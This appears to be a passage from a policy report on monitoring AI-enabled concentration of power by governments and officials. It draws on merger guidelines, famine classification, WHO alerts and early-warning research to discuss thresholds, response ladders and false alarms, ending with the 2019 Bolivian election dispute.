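A dashboard needs no weights, but readers can pick the chart that supports the view they already hold. Written rules for particular combinations of indicators make this harder. For example, a monitor could require a review whenever one office has exclusive access to the strongest models and the legislature has lost the power to inspect how that office uses them. If each condition meant a score of at least 0.7, only country B would require a review, although both countries have the same arithmetic mean.

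Country A may still deserve attention, because four moderate risks could result from steady erosion. Another rule could require a review if three or more indicators worsened by at least 0.1 within a year. Country A would qualify for review if all its scores had been 0.3 the year before, but not if they had been 0.5 for a decade.

An index can include combinations too. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines electoral democracy (P) with a measure of civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive (L):

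index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

Raising L from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the score where electoral democracy (P) is absent and 0.75 where it is complete. Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with P at 0.5 and L at 1 would score exactly 0.5. The formula is a reasonable way to make checks count for more when elections are real, but few legislators could explain it in a debate, while they could easily explain a rule about exclusive access and oversight.

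Rules for combinations still involve judgment. Somebody has to choose a cut-off such as 0.7, and twenty indicators make 190 possible pairs, far too many to turn into rules. The designers should include only combinations they can connect to a plausible route to unchecked power, and publish the list before they see the readings. Opponents could then dispute a specific claim, such as that exclusive access is dangerous without legislative oversight, which is more useful than arguing over whether a weight should be 0.15 or 0.2.

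The rules also need to cover missing information, because treating an unknown value as low would reward an office for withholding it. If an office is known to have exclusive access but refuses to say whether legislators can inspect its work, the monitor should report that it cannot rule out the dangerous combination and ask for the missing record.

Finally, both conditions must apply to the same monitored actor. If a company has exclusive access to a model and an unrelated army unit has escaped legislative oversight, these may be two separate problems. They would become a single problem if the company signed a contract to supply the unit with its model. A dashboard that recorded who supplied whom could show this connection on the day the contract became public.

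## Action thresholds and the responses attached to them

A dashboard rule that requires a review is incomplete unless it specifies who does the review, how long they have and what happens if they find a problem. A complete threshold has seven parts, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for the imaginary agency that replaced a justice ministry lawyer with software.

| Part | Surveillance example | What goes wrong without it |
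|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Outside officials who must approve an order, and orders per month | People argue about what the alarm concerns |
| Level or event | Fewer than two approvers, and orders double within a year | The agency can call any reading acceptable |
| Evidence required | The published decree and the agency's order log | A rumour is enough, or no proof ever is |
| Who confirms | Three auditors appointed by the legislature | The agency judges itself |
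| Response | A public question to the minister | Publicity without action |
| Deadline | 14 days to confirm, then 30 days for an answer | The minister promises to reply in due course |
| Standing down | Two outside approvers for six months running | The inquiry never ends, or ends when attention fades |

If the standing-down condition required only the return of a second approver, the agency could reinstate the lawyer for a week, end the inquiry and remove her again. Requiring six months of readings makes that much harder. Having a condition also protects the agency, which shouldn't face an open-ended inquiry after it has fixed the problem.

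### Four kinds of threshold

The second part of a threshold, the level or event, can take four forms. Each has a use in monitoring AI power concentration:

- **Level:** one commander can direct more than 5 per cent of an army's AI systems without a second signature.
- **Rate of change:** the share of surveillance orders that no human reads rises by ten percentage points in three months.
- **Single event:** a developer gives a president's office a model without the usual safeguards.
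- **Combination:** an agency removes a human approval and, within the same year, stops publishing how many orders it issues.

A threshold based only on the rate of change misses slow change. An army that automates 3 per cent of its posts each year would never cross a threshold of 5 percentage points a year, but after ten years it would have automated 30 per cent. A threshold based on an event needs no number, but it does need a definition tight enough that a developer can't avoid the threshold by leaving one trivial safeguard in place. A threshold that combines two changes is useful when each has a likely innocent explanation but the two together are harder to explain.

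### Merger guidelines: a level and a change

American competition authorities have long combined a level with a change. They measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI approaches 0 when there are many tiny companies and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. Suppose six companies supply AI to a country's ministries, with shares of 30, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The HHI is 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,050. If the companies with 15 and 5 per cent merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 15 × 5 = 150, to 2,200.

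Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They also presume this if the merger creates a company with over 30 per cent of the market and raises the HHI by more than 100. The imaginary merger meets the first test. It would not have met the 2010 test, which required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats the 2023 guidelines as the current standard in the third quarter of 2026.

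The companies can still rebut the presumption, but the further they are above the thresholds, the stronger the evidence they need. A monitor of AI power could borrow this idea. Once the surveillance agency had crossed its threshold, the burden of proof would shift from its critics to the agency, which would have to show that a real check remained.

The procedure also gives the authorities time to act. Companies planning a large merger must notify them and then wait, usually for 30 days, and a demand for more information extends the wait. A government decree, by contrast, can take effect on the day it is published. A law requiring agencies to give a month's notice before removing a human approval step would give a monitor a similar chance to act before the change took effect.

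But the thresholds in the merger guidelines apply only to mergers. If the company with 30 per cent of the ministries' business reached 60 per cent by winning contracts, the HHI would rise sharply and the guidelines would not apply, although other competition law might. A monitor should count dangerous changes regardless of their cause.

The result also depends heavily on what analysts count. The Nicholas Institute at Duke University uses the HHI in a dashboard on American electricity companies. It rates 39 states as highly concentrated by share of residential customers, but only 16 by generating capacity. It also warns that subsidiaries of one parent often report separately, which makes concentration look lower than it is. Analysts would likewise understate concentration in AI if they counted three suppliers with the same owner as rivals.

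Thresholds can also mark what is probably safe. Under the European Union's draft merger guidelines, a merger would normally count as harmless if the combined market share were below 25 per cent or the HHI were below 1,000. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* notes that the European Commission could still find harm below those levels. A monitor of AI power would also need to be able to find harm below its safe level, since a plotter who knew that level could stay just under it.

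### Famine: three conditions and a separate test of the evidence

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which a partnership of aid organisations and intergovernmental bodies runs, grades hunger in five phases. An area is in famine, the worst phase, when it meets three conditions. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) lists them:

- at least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food;
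- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

Requiring all three conditions guards against being misled by a single figure. Disease alone can push up deaths, for example, and a poor harvest may leave families short of food before children become malnourished. But waiting for all of them takes time, and in an area of 100,000 people the third condition means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month. The lower phases give donors earlier points at which to act. In USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2023), malnutrition of 10 to 15 per cent corresponds to a crisis, and 15 to 30 per cent with one to two daily deaths per 10,000 people corresponds to an emergency.

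An area can contain starving households without being classified as in famine, if those households make up less than 20 per cent of the population. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) therefore classifies households separately from areas. Similarly, a national average for AI power could hide that one ministry is no longer subject to any outside check.

The IPC keeps severity separate from confidence, which is its most useful feature for a monitor. A famine classification requires adequate evidence on all three outcomes. "Famine likely", now called famine with reasonable evidence, is equally severe but rests on limited evidence. A separate statement, "risk of famine", means there is a reasonable chance that famine will develop, even if that isn't the most likely outcome.

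Monitors of classified AI systems may never have complete evidence that a threshold has been crossed. If they could report only confirmed crossings, they would have to either say nothing or overstate what they know. A second category for probable crossings would let them report that an agency had probably removed its last outside check.

Local analysts can't confirm a famine until a committee of independent experts has reviewed the data, and FEWS NET (2024), an American-funded famine warning network, won't announce one without that review. There is also a procedure for resolving disagreements. In South Sudan in November 2020, analysts could not agree how many people in six counties were in the worst phase of food insecurity. According to the IPC (2020), they asked its global office for a quality review on 17 November. The reviewers found very worrying figures in one county, Pibor, and started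 the famine review two days later. A panel on AI power should have a similar procedure, or one member could block a finding indefinitely.

The weak part of the system is the response. Dawn reports that the IPC leaves formal declarations to governments and others, and a classification doesn't legally oblige anybody to send food. A classification can therefore have no effect, even though it is more authoritative evidence of starvation than almost any other source.

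### Why the World Health Organization added a higher level

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, start with a duty to report. A government must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

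The WHO's director-general then decides whether this is a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general must consult an expert committee but makes the final decision, as happened with mpox in July 2022 when the committee couldn't agree. The temporary recommendations that follow expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

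The rule has no numerical threshold, so it can be applied to diseases nobody has seen before. But until recently the WHO could declare only one level of emergency. It declared one over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and many governments did little until 11 March, when the director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the regulations. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response described February 2020 as a lost month. The emergency label also covered much smaller threats, so it gave governments little sense of scale.

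Countries agreed in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and the change took effect in September 2025. To qualify, a disease must already be an international emergency and require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. It must also have spread widely, exceeded the capacity of health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because high risk is enough, the WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fail.

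A higher alert level should make the most serious cases stand out, but the WHO's recommendations are not binding at either level, and the United States rejected the amendments that added the higher one. Extra levels would be more useful to a monitor of AI power if each came with a different response.

### An illustrative response ladder

The ladder below continues the surveillance example. Its thresholds and deadlines are invented, and none of the bodies in it has agreed to act on them. Each body has a legal power of the kind described, but the bodies come from more than one country.

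| Response | Threshold | Deadline | Body with a relevant power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Fewer than two outside approvers, and orders double within a year | 30 days | United States: FTC for companies, Government Accountability Office for agencies |
| Public report | The reply is late or contradicts the order log | 30 days | Netherlands: Court of Audit |
| Legislative hearing | The judge refuses under 2 per cent of orders for three months | 60 days | Germany: parliamentary committee of inquiry |
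| Independent audit | The agency withholds records from the hearing | 90 days | United Kingdom: Information Commissioner |
| Suspension | The audit finds orders that no outsider approved | 2 days | Italy: data protection authority |
| Court action | The agency ignores the suspension, or a new law removes the judge | 7 days to file | Germany: Federal Constitutional Court |

The FTC can order companies to answer questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act even when it doesn't suspect a violation. It used this power in January 2024 to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships. An inquiry like this takes few resources and does little harm if the explanation is innocent, so the threshold for starting one can be low.

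The choice of body matters most when the ruling party is the problem. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, so a government with a majority can't vote it down. The Dutch Court of Audit chooses its own investigations. The British Information Commissioner can compel companies and most public bodies to undergo a data-protection audit, but not the intelligence agencies.

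Someone other than the customer must be able to order a suspension. Under standard American contract terms, an agency's own contracting officer can usually order a supplier to stop work, but this is little help if the agency is the one being monitored. An outside regulator, Italy's data protection authority, restricted ChatGPT's use of personal data in March 2023. It then listed the changes OpenAI had to make, which gave the order a clear condition for ending, and the service returned about a month later. Competition authorities can also act before they have proved a whole case. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) describes a European Commission interim order of 9 June requiring Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. The Italian competition authority had imposed its own interim measures six months earlier.

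Courts can stop a system's use and also remove its legal basis. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that two states' rules on automated police data analysis violated the constitution. But a court usually has to wait for someone to bring a case, so the ladder should name who will file it and who will step in if they don't. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports allegations of political interference in merger decisions at the US Justice Department, and says that states and private parties are stepping in where they think federal enforcement has fallen short.

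An agency that used every day of every deadline, including the 14 days for confirmation, would take more than seven months to reach a suspension. That delay may be acceptable for slow erosion, but it would be absurd if a general had just gained sole command of an armed drone fleet. Some single events should therefore lead directly to the highest level of response. Whether this should happen automatically is a separate question.

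### Choosing a number without a history

Merger authorities can learn from decades of cases, but there is no similar record of AI-enabled coups from which to calculate the level at which danger begins. Even with such a record, the right threshold would depend on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed warnings. Without a record, designers can base thresholds on analogy, expert judgment, legal principle or the point at which reversal becomes difficult.

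Borrowing a threshold from another field provides a starting point and some reassurance that officials can apply it. For example, an HHI of 1,800 is a reasonable point to start asking questions about the companies that supply AI to a government. But the authorities chose that figure to detect harm to competition, so their choice isn't evidence that the same level endangers democracy. Similarly, the 1981 coup in Ghana, which ten soldiers carried out, shows that a tiny force can be enough to seize power, but not how often it is.

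Experts can suggest a threshold and indicate how uncertain it is. Suppose five experts say that a country should worry once one person commands 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of an army's AI systems, respectively. The spread of these answers is more informative than their median of 10 per cent. A monitor could request information at 5 per cent, where one expert is already worried, and reserve its strongest response for 40 per cent, where all five are. The answers justify this order of responses, but they don't show that any of the experts is right, since none has ever had a forecast of this kind tested.

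Legal principle can make a threshold legitimate. The 30 per cent share in the American guidelines comes from a 1963 judgment in which the Supreme Court said that 30 per cent clearly threatened undue concentration but didn't name the smallest share that would. The case gives weaker support to the accompanying 100-point rise in the HHI, because the banks involved had about 20 and 15 per cent of the market and their merger would have raised the index by roughly 600. European law uses different figures. Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted As Part Of The Modernisation Of EU* (2026) reports that a share of 50 per cent over a sustained period normally indicates dominance, while dominance is unlikely below 40 per cent. Neither set of figures marks a natural boundary. Principle supports a threshold more strongly when no estimate is needed. For example, if nobody may place a citizen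 under surveillance without an independent judge's approval, the threshold is the first surveillance order issued without that approval.

The remaining method works backwards from the last moment at which a response could succeed:

threshold = point of difficult reversal − (speed of change × time needed to respond)

Suppose an army could no longer operate without its AI systems once it had automated 40 per cent of its posts. If automation rises by 4 percentage points a year, and an inquiry followed by new legislation takes two years, the response has to begin at 40 − (4 × 2) = 32 per cent. If the pace doubles, the response has to begin at 24 per cent. One reason to plan for this delay is that, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue, AI governance often arrives after design choices have had effects that are difficult to undo. The calculation can justify a deadline for deciding, but it can't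 show that anyone intends to misuse the army, and experts would dispute the 40 per cent estimate.

For monitoring AI power, this method seems the best basis for the most burdensome responses, because it concerns whether a society can still correct a mistake. Less burdensome responses can rest on weaker grounds, and there is also a practical reason to start with them. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's new, much longer merger notification form. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026) explains that the agency could not identify any past illegal merger that the form would have prevented. The FTC appealed, but a regulator that imposed heavy reporting duties to prevent an AI-enabled coup would have even fewer past cases to cite. Modest requests for information would build a record, and a legislature could itself write the more demanding thresholds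 into law.

Any initial threshold will need revision. In September 2026, France raised the turnover levels at which companies must notify mergers, which had not changed since 2008. The Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the increase will exempt an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of the deals the old levels covered. AI thresholds could become outdated much faster. But Ferguson, then FTC chairman, warned in his memo *Merger Guidelines* (2025) that guidelines lose most of their value if every new administration rewrites them. A monitor could schedule a review every two years and publish readings against both the old and new thresholds for a year after each change, so that nobody could hide a deterioration by moving the threshold.

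## False alarms and missed warnings

A monitor will sometimes be wrong, however often its designers revise its thresholds. Lowering a threshold reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To choose a threshold, the designers need to estimate how often each error would occur and how much harm it would do.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor watches 100 countries for ten years, or 1,000 country-years, and a dangerous concentration of power begins in 10 of those country-years. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those 10 and in 10 per cent of the other 990.

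| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 hits | 99 false alarms | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 missed warning | 891 all-clears | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of events that the monitor warned about, 9 out of 10. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful country-years in which it raised an alarm, 99 out of 990. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are true, or about 8 per cent, even though both rates look good.

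Most alarms are false because the base rate is low. Only 1 per cent of country-years contain an event, so the monitor has 99 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to detect an event. An alarm still raises the probability of an event from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. But if there were only one event per 1,000 country-years, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the base rate for AI power concentration, so a monitor that published a probability would have to give a wide range.

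Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are true to 48 per cent, whereas a perfect hit rate would raise it only to about 9 per cent. The monitor could also require two indicators to agree. If both had the error rates above and their errors were independent, 45 per cent of the joint alarms would be true, but the monitor would miss about two events instead of one.

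Weather forecasters often report the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. In the example above, the false-alarm ratio is 92 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a government that wanted to discredit the monitor could quote the higher one, while the monitor's supporters could quote the lower. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*). The monitor's alarms would also need an expiry date, or its staff could claim that a takeover in 2035 had vindicated an alarm from 2027.

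### When a weak alarm is worth acting on

An alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being true may sound too weak to act on, but that depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a dangerous concentration of power is under way, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed warning. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

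p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed warning (M) does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm (F), the bar for responding is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, and the 8 per cent alarm justifies a response. If it does only twice as much harm, the bar is 33 per cent and the alarm doesn't justify one. M should include only harm that the response would prevent. If a response worked half the time, M would fall from fifty times F to twenty-five times F, and the bar would rise to about 4 per cent.

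The same alarm can justify one response and not another. Suppose that responding to a real problem would prevent 50 units of harm. If a needless request for information does 1 unit of harm, the request is justified when the probability of a real problem is above 2 per cent. Needlessly suspending a system that a police force relies on might do 25 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent. The mild steps at the bottom of a response ladder should therefore have low thresholds. A request for information will usually prevent less harm than a suspension, so its true threshold is higher than 2 per cent, but the agency's reply may also change the probability. If the reply raised it from 8 to 40 per cent, suspension would become worthwhile.

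Choosing F and M is a value judgement best made before any alarm. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, propose setting the probability threshold in advance from the policymaker's preferences alone, instead of fitting it to past crises. In their simulations and tests on real data, this produced more stable thresholds and better predictions of new cases. The method suits a field with no past crises to fit, but someone still has to estimate p.

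### How financial early warning weighs the errors

Economists who try to predict financial trouble have put the preference between the two errors into a formula. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators on data from 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They wanted to predict booms in share and property prices that were followed by three years of unusually weak growth. An indicator gave a signal when it passed its threshold, and the signal counted as correct if a costly boom began within six quarters. They scored each indicator with a loss function:

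L = θ × (share of pre-boom quarters missed) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate)

The weight θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means the policymaker cares more about missed warnings. A policymaker who never responds has a loss of θ, and one who always assumes a costly boom is coming has a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if its loss is lower than both.

With θ at 0.5, the best indicator was how far global private credit had risen above its trend. It signalled in 82 per cent of the quarters before costly booms and in 32 per cent of the other quarters. Its loss was 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25, half the loss from ignoring it. With θ at 0.6, the best threshold for the same indicator was lower, so it signalled in 88 per cent of the pre-boom quarters but gave false alarms in 41 per cent of the others.

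The indicators were much less useful to policymakers with lopsided preferences. The best one reduced the loss by only 0.03 when θ was 0.2 and by 0.07 when it was 0.8. Someone worried enough about missing a crisis to have a θ of 0.8 does almost as well by assuming one is always coming. Requiring two indicators to agree also helped less than one might expect from the earlier arithmetic, improving on the best single indicator by only one or two percentage points. Economic indicators often move together, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

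These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Alessi and Detken used the whole sample to choose the threshold for a signal. They had 24 costly booms to learn from, whereas anyone monitoring AI power would have to learn from ordinary coups and democratic backsliding.

The weight θ is also easy to misread because the formula uses shares rather than counts, which leaves out the base rate. In the example of 1,000 country-years, one missed event adds a tenth to the share missed, while one false alarm adds only 1/990 to the false-alarm rate. Setting θ at 0.5 therefore treats one missed event as being as bad as 99 false alarms, although it sounds neutral. A committee that thought a missed event was as bad as 50 false alarms would need a θ of about 0.34.

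*On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* (Sarlin, 2013) proposed a version of the loss function that includes the base rate. In a comment on the paper, Alessi and Detken (2014) objected that this version's results are too sensitive to small changes in the preference weight and that policymakers would find it hard to use. The simpler formula, which omits the base rate, has some appeal where that rate is unknown. But a monitor that used it should also publish how many false alarms it treats as equal to one missed event, under several assumed base rates.

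Alessi and Detken suspected that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5. The public would blame a central banker who ended a boom because of a false alarm. Even after a correct warning, critics might complain about tight policy, because nobody can observe the crisis it prevented. A power monitor's staff would face similar incentives to stay quiet, which is another reason to fix the weight in advance.

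### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

A false alarm may do further harm by weakening the response to the next alarm. Most of the useful evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression model of casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. But casualty figures don't show who took shelter, so they are only indirect evidence of how false alarms affect people's behaviour.

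Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of the event about what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is strange if false alarms affect behavior by making people distrust warnings, so some other difference between the counties may explain the behavior.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more inclined to act. However, the average ratio for these respondents' counties was about 88 per cent, so the results may be of little use for predicting what happens when false alarms are rare.

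The evidence is mixed, but a monitor should allow for some fatigue because even a modest effect would do considerable harm. If the 99 false alarms in the example made officials ignore a fifth of the true ones, they would miss 1.8 more events. If each missed event did fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the added harm would be 90F, almost as much as the 99F that the false alarms cause directly.

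Raising the warning threshold to reduce false alarms can lead to more missed events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that American forecasters had adopted a higher threshold for warnings while their skill stayed the same, so they were likely to miss more tornadoes. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered public trust in the weather service.

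Alarms about AI power are also harder to check than tornado warnings. People usually know within an hour whether a tornado has arrived, but they may never know whether an official was planning to abuse a surveillance system. If an alarm led to an inquiry that made the official drop the plan, no abuse would occur and the alarm would look false. The monitor could publish an outcome for every alarm, such as confirmed, unfounded or unresolved, along with the evidence for it. It could also handle weak alarms through routine letters and save public warnings for stronger ones, which would take up less of the public's attention.

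### The dispute over expert ratings

Errors that occur at random in different countries are easier to manage than errors with a common cause. If every expert became gloomier at the same time, a monitor could raise false alarms in dozens of countries, and recruiting more experts wouldn't help. Political scientists disagree about whether a shift like this has already affected ratings of democracy.

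Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, collected measures that require little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and whether several parties can compete. They found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. For example, leaders who had reached their term limits tried to evade them in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend. Ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American watchdog group, fell modestly over the same decade. Little and Meng suspect that alarming news coverage or rising standards have made the experts behind such ratings harsher, but they accept that leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods that the paper's measures miss.

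In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend V-Dem, which several of them help to run. They argue that elected leaders now concentrate power mainly by weakening courts, the press and civil society, and that election results don't capture this well. In V-Dem's electoral index, 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022 and 11 clearly improved. They add that V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions, so pessimism would have to distort most experts' answers to many questions before it moved the index much. But they concede that the project's statistical model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter together.

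Other researchers have looked for the bias. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Helmke and colleagues (2024) found no sign of it in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy, though they say this was not a direct test. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) estimated democracy scores from observable data. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) reply that Weitzel and colleagues present the result as evidence of backsliding even though the changes are well within the margin of error. They also ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights.

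The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by V-Dem researchers (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88 per cent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), they gave their own countries an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Oddly, the global question significantly lowered experts' ratings of local restaurants, by 0.08.

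This is reassuring but not conclusive. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so it includes an effect larger than the one on restaurants. Changing the question order is also a much weaker influence than ten years of worrying headlines.

Ratings can also recover, which would be surprising if experts only became more pessimistic over time. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), experts' average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 by July 2026. But one country's ratings can't settle an argument about global averages.

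For a monitor, choosing between election results and expert ratings is partly a choice between risking missed warnings and risking false alarms. Election results are hard to dispute, but they change late, so a monitor that relied on them would miss warnings. Expert ratings can reflect subtle changes earlier, but the experts may share a bias. A sensible compromise would be to let a fall in expert ratings trigger a minor response, such as a request for information, and to require a dated decree, contract or log entry before any major one. The monitor could also do what V-Dem has done since 2020 and ask new experts to rate selected earlier years as well as recent ones, which would make a general shift in experts' standards easier to notice.

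### Whether an irreversible loss justifies almost any alarm

If nobody could undo a small group's use of AI to seize power, a missed warning would do enormous harm. As M grows, the bar F ÷ (F + M) approaches zero, which might suggest that almost any alarm justifies a response. The table tests this by adding up the losses over the same 1,000 country-years, assuming that every response to a real event succeeds.

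| Cost of each missed event | Never respond | Respond to alarms | Respond every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2F | 20F | 101F | 990F |
| 50F | 500F | 149F | 990F |
| 1,000F | 10,000F | 1,099F | 990F |

Once a missed event is more than 891 times as harmful as a false alarm, the least harmful policy overall is to respond in every country every year, and the monitor serves no purpose. Taken literally, this argument supports permanent safeguards more than alarms. That makes sense for safeguards that impose little burden, and a country should require a judge to approve surveillance orders whether or not anyone has seen a warning sign. But the argument fails for drastic responses, because 990 unnecessary shutdowns of government systems would do great damage, and courts would probably stop authorising them long before the 990th.

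The argument also tends to leave out irreversible harm from the response itself. An army that switched off its AI systems during an invasion could lose territory for good. Emergency powers can also become permanent, even if whoever raised the alarm did so in good faith. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance of a takeover, and emergency powers would halve it but carry a 5 per cent chance that officials never give them up. The total risk would rise to about 9 per cent. Making the loss a thousand times worse wouldn't change which option is riskier, since the same loss is possible either way.

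Waiting for more information can also be worthwhile. Suppose a missed event costs 50F, and a second, independent check has the same 90 per cent hit rate and 10 per cent false-alarm rate as the monitor. Responding at once to all 108 alarms would cost 99F. Responding only to alarms confirmed by the second check would lead to about 10 unnecessary responses and 0.9 additional missed events, at a total cost of about 55F. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of a real takeover becoming unstoppable during the check is below about 11 per cent. If a missed event cost more than 99F, however, responding immediately would be better, because the second check would sometimes miss a real plot.

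A temporary freeze can avoid much of this dilemma. If a court suspended the decree that replaced the justice ministry lawyer with software, the lawyer could keep reviewing orders for 30 days while auditors examined the agency's records. A false alarm would delay the agency a little, but the lawyer's review would still be in place if the alarm was true. But a freeze would do little to stop a general who already had sole command of an armed drone fleet.

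## How alarms can be used as pretexts

A tornado doesn't change course because a forecaster has issued a warning about it, but a general might. Counting hits and false alarms treats the chance of a takeover as fixed before the alarm. In politics the alarm itself can change that chance, because it gives everyone involved a new fact to use. It can do harm in four ways, even if it is accurate:

- a ruler cites it to take emergency powers;
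- rivals cite it to justify removing someone unlawfully;
- the people it accuses move sooner, because they expect someone to stop them;
- the public stops trusting the monitor, so later alarms carry less weight.

An alarm can also lead someone to attempt a coup sooner than he otherwise would. Suppose a general values keeping his post at 60 and ruling the country at 100, and that a failed coup or a dismissal is worth nothing to him. If a coup has a 50 per cent chance of success, attempting one is worth 50, so he stays loyal. Then an alarm convinces him that he has a 30 per cent chance of dismissal. Staying loyal is now worth only 42, so he does better by attempting a coup immediately, even though he may have planned nothing before the alarm.

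If the response instead restored the requirement for a second signature to use his drone fleet, and this cut the coup's chance of success to 30 per cent, striking would be worth only 30 and he would wait, even under threat of dismissal. A monitor should therefore favour responses that make a takeover harder over those that threaten the person, and the obstacle should be in place before the accusation becomes public.

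80,000 Hours warns that talk of power concentration could start a scramble for power, with people trying to seize it because they think everyone else is about to. It also notes that describing how small groups could take over may give those groups ideas.

### Bolivia, 2019: a disputed finding

Evo Morales stood for a fourth term as president on 20 October 2019. Voters had rejected his proposal to lift the term limit in 2016, but the Constitutional Court set the limit aside the following year. Because he won less than half the vote, he needed a lead of more than ten points to avoid a second round. According to the European Union Election Expert Mission's *Bolivia 2019 Final Report*, the electoral tribunal announced on election night that he led by 7.87 points, with about 84 per cent of votes counted, and then stopped updating the preliminary results for almost a day. When the updates resumed,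 his lead soon passed ten points, and the final figure was 10.57.

The Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body with observers in the country, said on 21 October that the change was hard to explain. The government invited the OAS to audit the results and agreed to be bound by the findings. On 10 November the OAS recommended a new election under a new tribunal, and Morales agreed. Later that day, after violent clashes and a wave of resignations, the head of the armed forces publicly suggested that Morales resign, and he did. Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator, took office on 12 November. Morales said he was the victim of a coup. The OAS secretary general said Morales had attempted a "self-coup", in which a sitting leader breaks the law to stay in power.

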